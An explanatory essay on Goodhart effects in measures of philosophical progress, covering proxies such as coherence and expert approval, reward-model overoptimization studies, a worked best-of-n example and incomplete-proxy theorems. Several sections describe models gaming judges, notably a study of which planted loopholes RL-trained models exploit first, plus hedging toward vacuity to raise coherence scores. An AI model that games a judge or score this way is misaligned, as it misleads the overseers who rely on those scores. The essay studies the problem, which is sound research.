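# Goodhart effects on measures of philosophical progress

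## What counts as a proxy for philosophical progress

A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure stops tracking the quality it stands for because somebody is optimizing the measure. Philosophy is a hard case because nobody can look up whether a theory of free will, for example, is true. Philosophers instead rely on indirect signs, such as whether the theory is coherent, is well regarded by experts, withstands objections, and offers anything new. Each sign is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the *target*, which here is real philosophical progress. For most of the subject's history, only philosophers could optimize these proxies, one paper at a time. AI developers can now train a language model to score highly on nearly anything that a judge can rate numerically.

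### Questions without an answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual*, roughly, if nobody can realistically find out the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for settling it. People can still make progress on such a question by considering and debating arguments. Whether utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) is the best theory of ethics is a conceptual question, because moral philosophers don't agree on what would settle it. Whether the Riemann conjecture, a claim closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, is true is an open question but not a conceptual one, because mathematicians agree that a proof others can check line by line would settle it.

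Many fields mix conceptual and mathematical questions. Voting theorists, for example, face the conceptual question of which properties a voting rule should have and the mathematical question of whether a given list of properties is consistent.

The border between conceptual and ordinary questions also moves. In *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, calls philosophy "extremely slow". He thinks it has been most useful for finding faster methods, those of science and logic, which other people then applied to individual problems. If he is right, some of the greatest philosophical progress consists of turning conceptual questions into ordinary ones, and observers can recognize it only afterwards.

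Progress in philosophy most obviously means reaching true answers. Daly's *Persistent philosophical disagreement* cites Peter van Inwagen as a staunch pessimist, who holds that metaphysics has no established facts to learn except facts about what various people have thought. That may be too gloomy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that philosophers now know that logical positivism is false (the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if experience or logic can verify it), although serious people once believed it. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, but invites readers who disagree to substitute another example, which illustrates how hard it is to agree on which answers are true. Even if philosophers do know such things, they took a long time to find them out,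 so this standard doesn't help someone who has to grade a new argument now.

Progress could instead mean better arguments. Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially in a debate. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could reply with trolley problems, where people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than consequences, or say that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. Without deciding whether utilitarianism is true, a reader can see that both objections are sensible, that the trolley objection is more central, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but nearly irrelevant if Alice has restricted herself to finite cases. The researchers concede that they can't give much theoretical justification for their view. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, while opponents in those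 debates often agree on which arguments matter.

But a good argument can have a false conclusion. Each chapter of Daniel Korman's textbook *Learning from Arguments* argues at length for a controversial thesis, such as that death isn't bad for you or that taxation is immoral. The arguments are good enough to teach from, yet Korman tells readers that he accepts two of the conclusions, is undecided about three, and is certain that five can't be right.

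Clearer distinctions are another possible proxy. Separating whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame for it clears up many disputes. A useless distinction only adds vocabulary, but it can look much like a useful one when it is first published. Understanding is even harder to assess, because readers can feel that they understand an idea when they don't. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, remarks that memorizing Deleuze and Guattari's definition of a "rhizome" does little to help anyone apply it. Asking people to apply an idea is a better test than asking them to recite it, but someone still has to judge, without an answer key, whether they applied it well.

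Some people would rather judge philosophy by what it helps people do. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argues that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without contact with reality, and expects to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clear up, the commenter mentioned practical decision-making and personal values. That is a fair answer for parts of ethics, but it is hard to see how running a company would bear on whether numbers exist.

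### Four proxies

People cannot measure philosophical progress directly, so they rely on proxies. The four most important are coherence, expert approval, survival of objections and apparent novelty.

*Coherence* means that the parts of a position don't contradict one another and, ideally, support one another. A theory that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. And if a philosopher works on several problems separately and the answers fit together without being forced to, that is some evidence for all of them, much as two witnesses who have never met are more credible when their accounts agree.

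*Approval by experts* is evidence of good work because specialists know the literature and have seen the usual mistakes. They can also recognize work better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to know that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. As long as writers are trying to get the answer right, experts who approve of their work are probably responding to its quality.

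*Survival of objections* is how well a claim has withstood criticism. If able and strongly motivated critics have tried to refute a thesis for thirty years and failed, it probably contains no simple mistake. The inference depends on the critics having made a serious effort and on the thesis being definite enough to be wrong.

*Apparent novelty* is how new a piece of work looks to someone who knows the field. Much progress consists of saying what nobody has said before, and when people are honestly stuck on a problem, an unfamiliar idea is often an option they had missed. Because nonsense can also be new, apparent novelty is probably the weakest of the four signs even in good conditions.

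### Goodhart's law

Those reasons all assume that nobody is aiming at the sign itself. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody tries to use it as a means of control. For example, a quantity that has long moved in step with the economy may stop doing so when a central bank starts using it to steer the economy.

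The popular version is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number people aim at, which is the proxy, not the quality behind it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with this wording and uses schools as an example. When standardized test scores become the goal, teachers may start teaching to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of how well the school educates. The paper traces the same pattern through neuroscience, economics and ecology. It claims that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the underlying goal.

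John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial. The slogan omits this, though Goodhart's own wording, "tend to", allows for it. A pupil who cannot read will still do badly on most tests, however much the teacher drills them. The law has several formal variants, which differ in how the link between a proxy and its target breaks. A proxy can lose a little of its information or nearly all of it, depending partly on how hard people try to raise it.

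### Three ways to push

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects or trains outputs for a high proxy score. It acts on philosophical writing in three main ways.

In reinforcement learning from a judge's score, a language model writes an answer and a *judge*, who may be a person or another AI model, scores it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats many times. The algorithm receives only the score, not the reasons for it. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers with a confident tone, training pushes the model towards that tone as well as towards better arguments, and the tone may be easier to learn.

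In best-of-n selection, the model writes *n* answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. If the answers are independent draws and no two scores tie, the winner falls on average at the *n*/(*n*+1) quantile of the model's score distribution, which is about the 99th percentile for 100 answers. Best-of-n is therefore good at finding rare answers, including rare bad ones. If one in a hundred of the model's answers sounds impressive but is empty, a batch of 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one, and such an answer is likely to win if the judge overrates that kind. Best-of-n can only select from answers the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common.

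Publication is a much older form of pressure, and it acts on people. Referees recommend some papers, editors print them, and printed papers help their authors get jobs. Journals filter papers much as best-of-n filters answers. They also train authors, because philosophers learn what referees accept, teach it to their students, and may leave the profession if they never learn it. None of this requires cheating. A young philosopher who sincerely wants to do good work, and learns what good work is from what gets published, is also responding to the proxy.

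### Why optimize AI for philosophy at all

Philosophers have begun to use AI whether or not anyone trains it for them. In a complaint published in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman writes that philosophy social media has spent the past year discussing academics who actively embrace AI in their research. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI tools could change philosophy as much as writing did, and that philosophers have a prima facie obligation to help develop them.

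People who worry about AI have a different motive. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. He first saw three ways to get them. Humans could solve the important problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI, they could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning and program that in, or the AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. He later added two more hopeful scenarios, in which technological progress pauses for a long period of reflection, or AIs stay under the control of users who care about getting philosophy right. All five look difficult to him because of competition and poor coordination. Cooper and colleagues start from the milder view that if AI is going to improve anyway,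 it makes sense to speed up skills that are likely to do good and aren't closely tied to general capability.

Several writers, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, have proposed ways to make AIs better at philosophy. In a proposal from Bentham's Bulldog, human philosophers grade AIs on philosophical competence, and developers modify the AIs to do better. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders are supposed to reward skill in reasoning, not agreement with their own views. The plan can work if judges at every level can assess philosophers somewhat better than themselves, though Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that this is guaranteed. The plan uses expert approval as a proxy for philosophical competence and repeatedly optimizes for it. If the human graders overrate some feature of philosophical prose, the first generation will learn to produce it and may then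 reward it in the second.

### Whether philosophy will lag behind

Dai (2024) suspects that AI will get good at philosophy later than at almost everything else. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to the hands drawn by image generators of the time, which produced fine landscapes but people with six fingers. Hands were hard partly because they take so many poses and the training data contained few good pictures of them. Dai expected image generators to overcome this problem because hand anatomy holds no deep mystery, anyone can spot a bad hand, and developers can take more photographs of hands if they need them.

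Philosophy poses the same problems for AI as drawing hands. High-quality texts are scarce, a lot of unhelpful text is labeled "philosophy", and the subject makes up a small share of the training data. But the remedies available for hands are missing, because nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, nobody has a good explicit account of how it works, and it is hard to tell how well an AI is doing. Dai later noted in the comments that AI-generated hands had become a lot better, which fits what he said about hands but doesn't settle whether he was right about philosophy.

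A commenter on the post drew a distinction that matters for proxies. Perhaps the record contains good philosophy that people can recognize, and the problem is sorting it from the bad. Or perhaps people can't reliably tell good from bad, in which case sorting won't produce a good training set. Dai replied that he gives some credence to each possibility.

He also argues that developers may spend more on technical ability because demand for it is greater. In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, another commenter suspected that the gap could instead shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophical progress and AI might have more room to improve there. The commenter called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

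*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, the fullest reply to Dai, starts from the views of Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford. Williamson holds that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. The post argues that if the methods of philosophy and science aren't fundamentally different, an AI that can carry out those of science should be able to carry out those of philosophy. And if progress comes from thousands of small contributions rather than from rare visionaries, many copies of an AI can work on subproblems in parallel. The post's writer still thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but without much confidence. One reason to agree with Dai, raised in the comments, is that science and mathematics have formal theories of their own reasoning, however imperfect,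 while philosophy has nothing remotely like them. For science, the example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule for learning from data that favours simple hypotheses.

Bentham's Bulldog expresses a similar hope by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability as a by-product. Training machines for general intelligence might also give them philosophical ability. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the weak point of this argument is that better reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so a system with wrong starting points would stay wrong.

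The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared AI models' ratings of philosophical critiques with those of human experts. Newer and larger models generally came closer to the experts, as the shared-abilities view predicts, but the "thinking" modes behind the recent gains in mathematics and coding made little difference, which is closer to what Dai would expect. Those models are now at least a year old. In a 2026 interview, Forethought, a research organisation, was still asking Dai whether the wisdom of frontier AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

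One commenter on the hands post expected philosophical competence to develop more or less by default, through the existing literature and human feedback, and thought people would easily notice if it didn't. The commenter accepted that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward philosophy that merely looks good, but saw this as one instance of a general problem, no more pressing than bad economic policies that look good. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from bad economic policy. He was more worried about AIs that developers have optimized for persuasion, and about people who have no defence against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

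## How optimization separates a proxy from what it measures

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the link between a proxy and its target can break, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together. They imagine a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and acts on that metric. In philosophy, the regulator could be a journal editor, a hiring committee or a company training a language model.

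### Four variants

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. An imperfect proxy measures the quality plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large positive error. Suppose a hiring committee ranks 200 writing samples by one reader's grade. The top sample is probably good, but probably also lucky, for example because its style suits that reader. A second reader will usually like it less. Every inexact metric has this problem, but the damage is limited because samples with higher grades are still better on average, though by less than the grades suggest.

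*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was just an approximation that worked in the observed range. Among ordinary journal articles, those that answer more objections may well be better, but someone who maximizes the count will end up with an article that answers 300 objections, most of which nobody would raise. In other cases, a different process produces the extreme values. Ordinary theories with few contradictions tend to be the work of careful people, but the theories with the fewest contradictions may claim almost nothing.

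*Causal* failure requires an intervention, not just a choice among existing options. Suppose that philosophers who read widely write better arguments and also longer bibliographies. The length of a bibliography is then a fair proxy for the quality of the argument, but using a language model to add forty references would raise the metric without improving the argument. A regulator can also intervene between the goal and the metric. If good arguments attract workshops, and workshops lead to citations, a university can increase citations by paying for a workshop on a weak argument. The regulator can also intervene on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. A course in essay writing might improve both students' arguments and their grades, but once every student has the same writing skills, the remaining differences in grades are a weaker guide to who argues well.

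*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with different goals. Suppose a government appoints ethics advisers by citation count, and a lobby that knows this helps philosophers who share its views to get cited. The government ends up with advisers who hold the lobby's views, although it never selected for those views. Whoever sets the measure can also create the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a journal rewarded authors for every published objection they answered, it could lead friends to publish weak objections for one another to answer.

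### A worked example

Regressional failure has an exact formula when the proxy is the sum of a quality and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

average quality at score *p* = μ_Q + (*p* − μ_Q − μ_E) × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Here μ_Q and μ_E are the means of quality and error, and σ_Q and σ_E are their standard deviations. The fraction on the right is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from quality. If the fraction is one fifth, an output that scores ten points above average has an expected quality two points above average.

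Suppose a language model writes philosophical essays whose quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a judge's error has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An essay's expected quality is then 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, of its proxy score, and the proxy's standard deviation is √5, about 2.24. The best of ten independent normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the essay the judge scores highest out of ten has an average proxy score of about 3.4 and an average quality of about 0.7. With an error-free judge, its average quality would be 1.54. Selecting with the noisy judge still improves quality, and choosing from more essays always raises the expected quality further, though slowly. With 10,000 essays, the winner's quality would average about 1.7.

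Now suppose one essay in 1,000 is a trick that the judge badly overrates. Tricks have a mean quality of −2 and a mean proxy score of 8, with the same spread as other essays. They are too rare to affect the average, and someone who reads 100 random essays has a 90% chance of seeing none. The figures below follow from these assumptions.

| Essays per batch (*n*) | Chance that a trick wins | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average quality |
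|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 8% | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 20% | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 46% | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| 3,000 | 77% | 9.8 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 11.4 | −1.2 |

The quality of the top-scoring essay peaks at about 0.9, in batches of roughly 70 essays. In batches of 1,000, the top-scoring essay is about as good as one picked at random. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten tricks, and the highest-scoring trick gets around 11.4, compared with around 8.6 for the highest-scoring ordinary essay. The winner is therefore almost always a trick, and winning tricks have an average quality of about −1.3. The winning proxy score rises with batch size throughout the table, so a user who sees only scores has no reason to stop generating more essays.

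The regressional formula still holds for ordinary essays and for tricks separately. It fails for the mixture because the judge now makes its largest errors on the worst essays, so error and quality are no longer independent. In batches of more than 10,000 essays, selection mostly picks the better tricks and the winner's quality slowly rises again, but it would take a batch of about 150 million essays to bring that quality back to zero.

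The curve can have a different shape under other assumptions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes for true quality as optimization gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. Immediate decline can occur in philosophy if the judge's taste is bad enough. If obscure essays are worse and the judge prefers them, the chosen essay will be worse on average than one picked at random, even when there are only two to choose from.

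### Overoptimization curves

To compare experiments, researchers need a measure of how far optimization has moved a model from where it started. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the optimized system, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the output has become than it was under the original model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-*n* selection the standard formula is

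KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

which gives 1.4 nats for *n* = 10, 3.6 for *n* = 100 and 8.2 for *n* = 10,000. Multiplying the batch by ten adds a little over two nats, so best-of-*n* is an expensive way to move far. The formula assumes that the model practically never repeats itself. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. This makes sense. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", a thousandth sample adds almost nothing.

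Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the classic measurements. Asking people to rate enough outputs would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that assigns scores to answers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

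The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With a larger α, the gold score rises faster at first, and with a larger β, it starts to fall sooner. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed it on batches of up to 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked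 at almost the same distance.

They connect the constants to the four variants. Regressional failure appears as the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score, and cannot by itself make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect to see adversarial failure, because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models that could.

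Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization in both methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

Studies in the four years since these experiments have repeatedly found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again reports the rise and fall for ordinary best-of-*n* selection.

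Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies, on prompts that included coding and mathematics. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. The term in *M* has a simple explanation. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others, so an optimizer can do no better than find the best of those 2*M*, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization has no more information to work with and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

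When data is the limiting factor, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a project with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. This is discouraging for philosophy, where expert comparisons are slow and expensive.

Creative writing is probably closer to philosophy than any of these domains, since it has no answer key either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes 79% of the time on stories it had not seen. Smaller judges learned to imitate the gold judge and then supplied the preferences for training story-writing models. The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories than those that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons,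 the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

One writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, but had dropped to 501 by the end of the run. A writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge finished at 542. So a judge's accuracy on existing work is a poor guide to what happens when a model optimizes against it. However, the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, which confounds the comparison, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

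These curves all measure the gap between a proxy and a gold standard that is another model or a popular vote. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. In philosophy, that mismatch may well be the larger gap. An experiment could show that a proxy tracks expert opinion perfectly without showing that the essays are getting closer to the truth.

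### Rare but enormous errors

How bad overoptimization gets also depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two randomly chosen people together own a billion dollars, almost certainly only one of them is very rich. Height has light tails, so two people with a very large combined height are probably both tall.

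In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze a proxy that is the sum of quality and independent error. Suppose somebody keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the remaining outputs grows without limit. But if the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, average quality falls back toward that of the unselected outputs, because an enormous score is then much more likely to come from an enormous error than from high quality. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the result is no worse than not optimizing at all.

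The same paper shows that a limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance that the judge overrates an output by more than *t* points is 1/*t*². The original model then produces an output overrated by more than 1,000,000 points once in a trillion times. A model that produces such outputs once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.0002 nats, because it nearly always behaves as before. A developer who watched only the average score and the divergence would see a large improvement from a tiny change.

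Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly didn't find them. Scores for text written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains, which required a large KL divergence. One test on random text was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues consider it possible that future reward models will have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

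In philosophy a judge will often grade on a bounded scale, say from 1 to 10, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But moderate errors can still do a lot of damage if they consistently favour bad work. In the worked example, quality falls far below its starting point even though no error has a heavy tail. The favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt is true in practice.

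### Proxies that leave something out

So far the proxy has been true quality plus some error. A proxy can also measure some aspects of quality exactly and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An AI system maximizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

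Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, total value is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality will raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to zero, which reduces total value to 14.1. From a less balanced start, total value can rise for a while before it falls.

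Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, it drives every attribute the proxy omits to its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the system could give up some of it to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. They also give a condition under which maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that for every level of true utility, however low, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact. Here this means roughly that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or drops true utility below that level.

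In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026, PhilSci-Archive, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth accepts the theorems but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and often they can't. Suppose value is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and the resources allow at most about 4.25 of one with none of the other. Maximizing happiness alone then gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, even though all the beauty is gone. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

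In another way the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by squeezing the values in the same example into a fixed range. The ranking of the states doesn't change, and maximizing happiness still leads to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in the best achievable states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never leads to the best state, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that any achievable state in which this attribute is at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than doing nothing.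 Neth's example is a department that maximizes its number of publications. Giving up a little significance to publish more papers may be fine, but no number of papers makes up for losing all significance.

Neth's criticism of compactness seems right, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. Optimization removes the attributes a proxy omits, and under Actual Balance, losing one of them would be worse than the status quo. Actual Balance is still useful, because the dispute now depends on a question people can ask about each proxy. If philosophers maximized coherence and lost everything else, the result would almost certainly be worse than the philosophy they have now, since a perfectly coherent set of falsehoods is worth little.

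The results concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins. They also fit some proxies better than others. Coherence is plausibly one part of good philosophy, as the model requires, whereas expert approval is only a sign that usually accompanies it. Neth argues that the theorem about omitted attributes extends to signs of this kind, but it remains to be asked whether approval and quality compete for the same resources. They do when an author has a limited number of words and can use them either to improve the argument or to flatter the likely referees.

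### Which trick comes first

None of these models predicts which of a judge's many weaknesses an AI system will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested, in mathematics, the simple rule that the system will first exploit the trick with the highest *exposure*. A trick's exposure is its propensity (how often the system produces it) multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it (how often the judge accepts it as good). Reinforcement learning can only reward what the system already produces and the judge accepts, so a trick's expected number of rewards per training step at the start of training is its exposure multiplied by the number of answers per step. That number is the same for every trick, so the trick with the highest exposure is expected to be rewarded most often at first.

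In one run, for example, one trick appeared in 2.1% of the model's answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. Another appeared in only 0.6%, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the first trick's exposure was 3.3 rewarded answers per step and the second's was 1.4. The model exploited the first trick earlier, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

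The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked on problems with whole-number answers, and an AI judge compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers studied 14 families of tricks, which are answers that contain no real mathematics but that judges sometimes accept, such as a bare claim to be correct. The model almost never produced these by itself, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. They rotated the amounts between runs so that each family was rare in some and more common in others, regardless of how readily the judge accepted it.

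The model exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest propensity in 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in nine.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge assessed about 98% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, and another about 93%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. This happened because the more accurate judge was easier to fool with the tricks the model produced.

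Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. On easy problems most of the eight earn a reward, so a successful trick scores only slightly above the average. On hard problems it may be the only rewarded answer, and its effect on training is then about 2.6 times as large on average. If this carries over to philosophy, the risk is greatest on questions where a model seldom earns a good score without a trick, which are presumably the questions on which people most want help.

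Exposure predicts only the first trick. In six runs, a second trick became established later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once nearly every answer contains the first trick, answers with that trick no longer score above average. A trick that the judge accepts more often can then replace it, if the model still occasionally produces that trick. A developer who measures exposure only at the start of training will miss the later trick.

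Lyu and colleagues tested one small model, with tricks they had planted and already knew how to detect. The problem would probably be worse in philosophy, for two reasons. The judge would have no correct answer to compare with, as is the case when AI systems grade essays against a list of criteria. And nobody would need to plant the tricks, because a model trained on philosophical writing will already hedge, use jargon and make grand claims some of the time.

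## Coherence and the cheap ways to reach it

Coherence is the easiest of the four proxies to check without an expert. A program can detect that two answers contradict each other even when nobody knows which is right, which makes coherence an attractive training signal for philosophy. But finding the false claim is only one way to remove a contradiction. An author can also *hedge*, weakening a claim until it conflicts with little. Enough hedging leads to *vacuity*, where the claim rules out little or nothing. Or the author can *bite the bullet*, accepting a counterintuitive consequence to keep the theory consistent.

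### What a coherence score measures

The weakest standard is logical consistency, which requires only that the claims could all be true together. Philosophers usually also want general principles to fit judgments about particular cases. Someone who says that only consequences matter, but thinks it wrong to kill one patient and give the organs to five others, has to give up one of these views or explain how they fit together. Language models can also fail to meet this standard. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgments. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) proposes testing for a similar failure by having a model adopt one ethical stance and judge a series of nearly identical scenarios.

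Some philosophers have tried to measure how strongly claims support one another. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, is

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If the score is above 1, each claim makes the other more probable. Unrelated claims score 1 and contradictory claims score 0.

A tautology, such as "either numbers exist or they don't", passes every consistency test because it cannot conflict with anything. Olsson points out in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001) that two tautologies score only 1 on Shogenji's measure of coherence, since 1/(1 × 1) = 1. Two equivalent claims with a probability of 1/10 each score 10.

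Tautologies do better on other measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an overlap measure, which divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Any two equivalent claims get the maximum score of 1, so two tautologies score as high as two equivalent, detailed theories. Whether empty claims score well depends on which measure a developer picks, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. *Why Coherence Matters* notes that the proposed measures may differ fundamentally in their assessments.

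Karl Popper pointed out that the more a scientific theory says, the more ways it can be wrong, so theories with more content are less probable. In ethics, "Lying is sometimes wrong" is almost certainly true but settles hardly any cases. "Lying is wrong exactly when it lowers total well-being" would in principle settle all of them, but is much more likely to be false. One simple measure of a claim's content is 1 minus its probability, which gives a tautology zero content.

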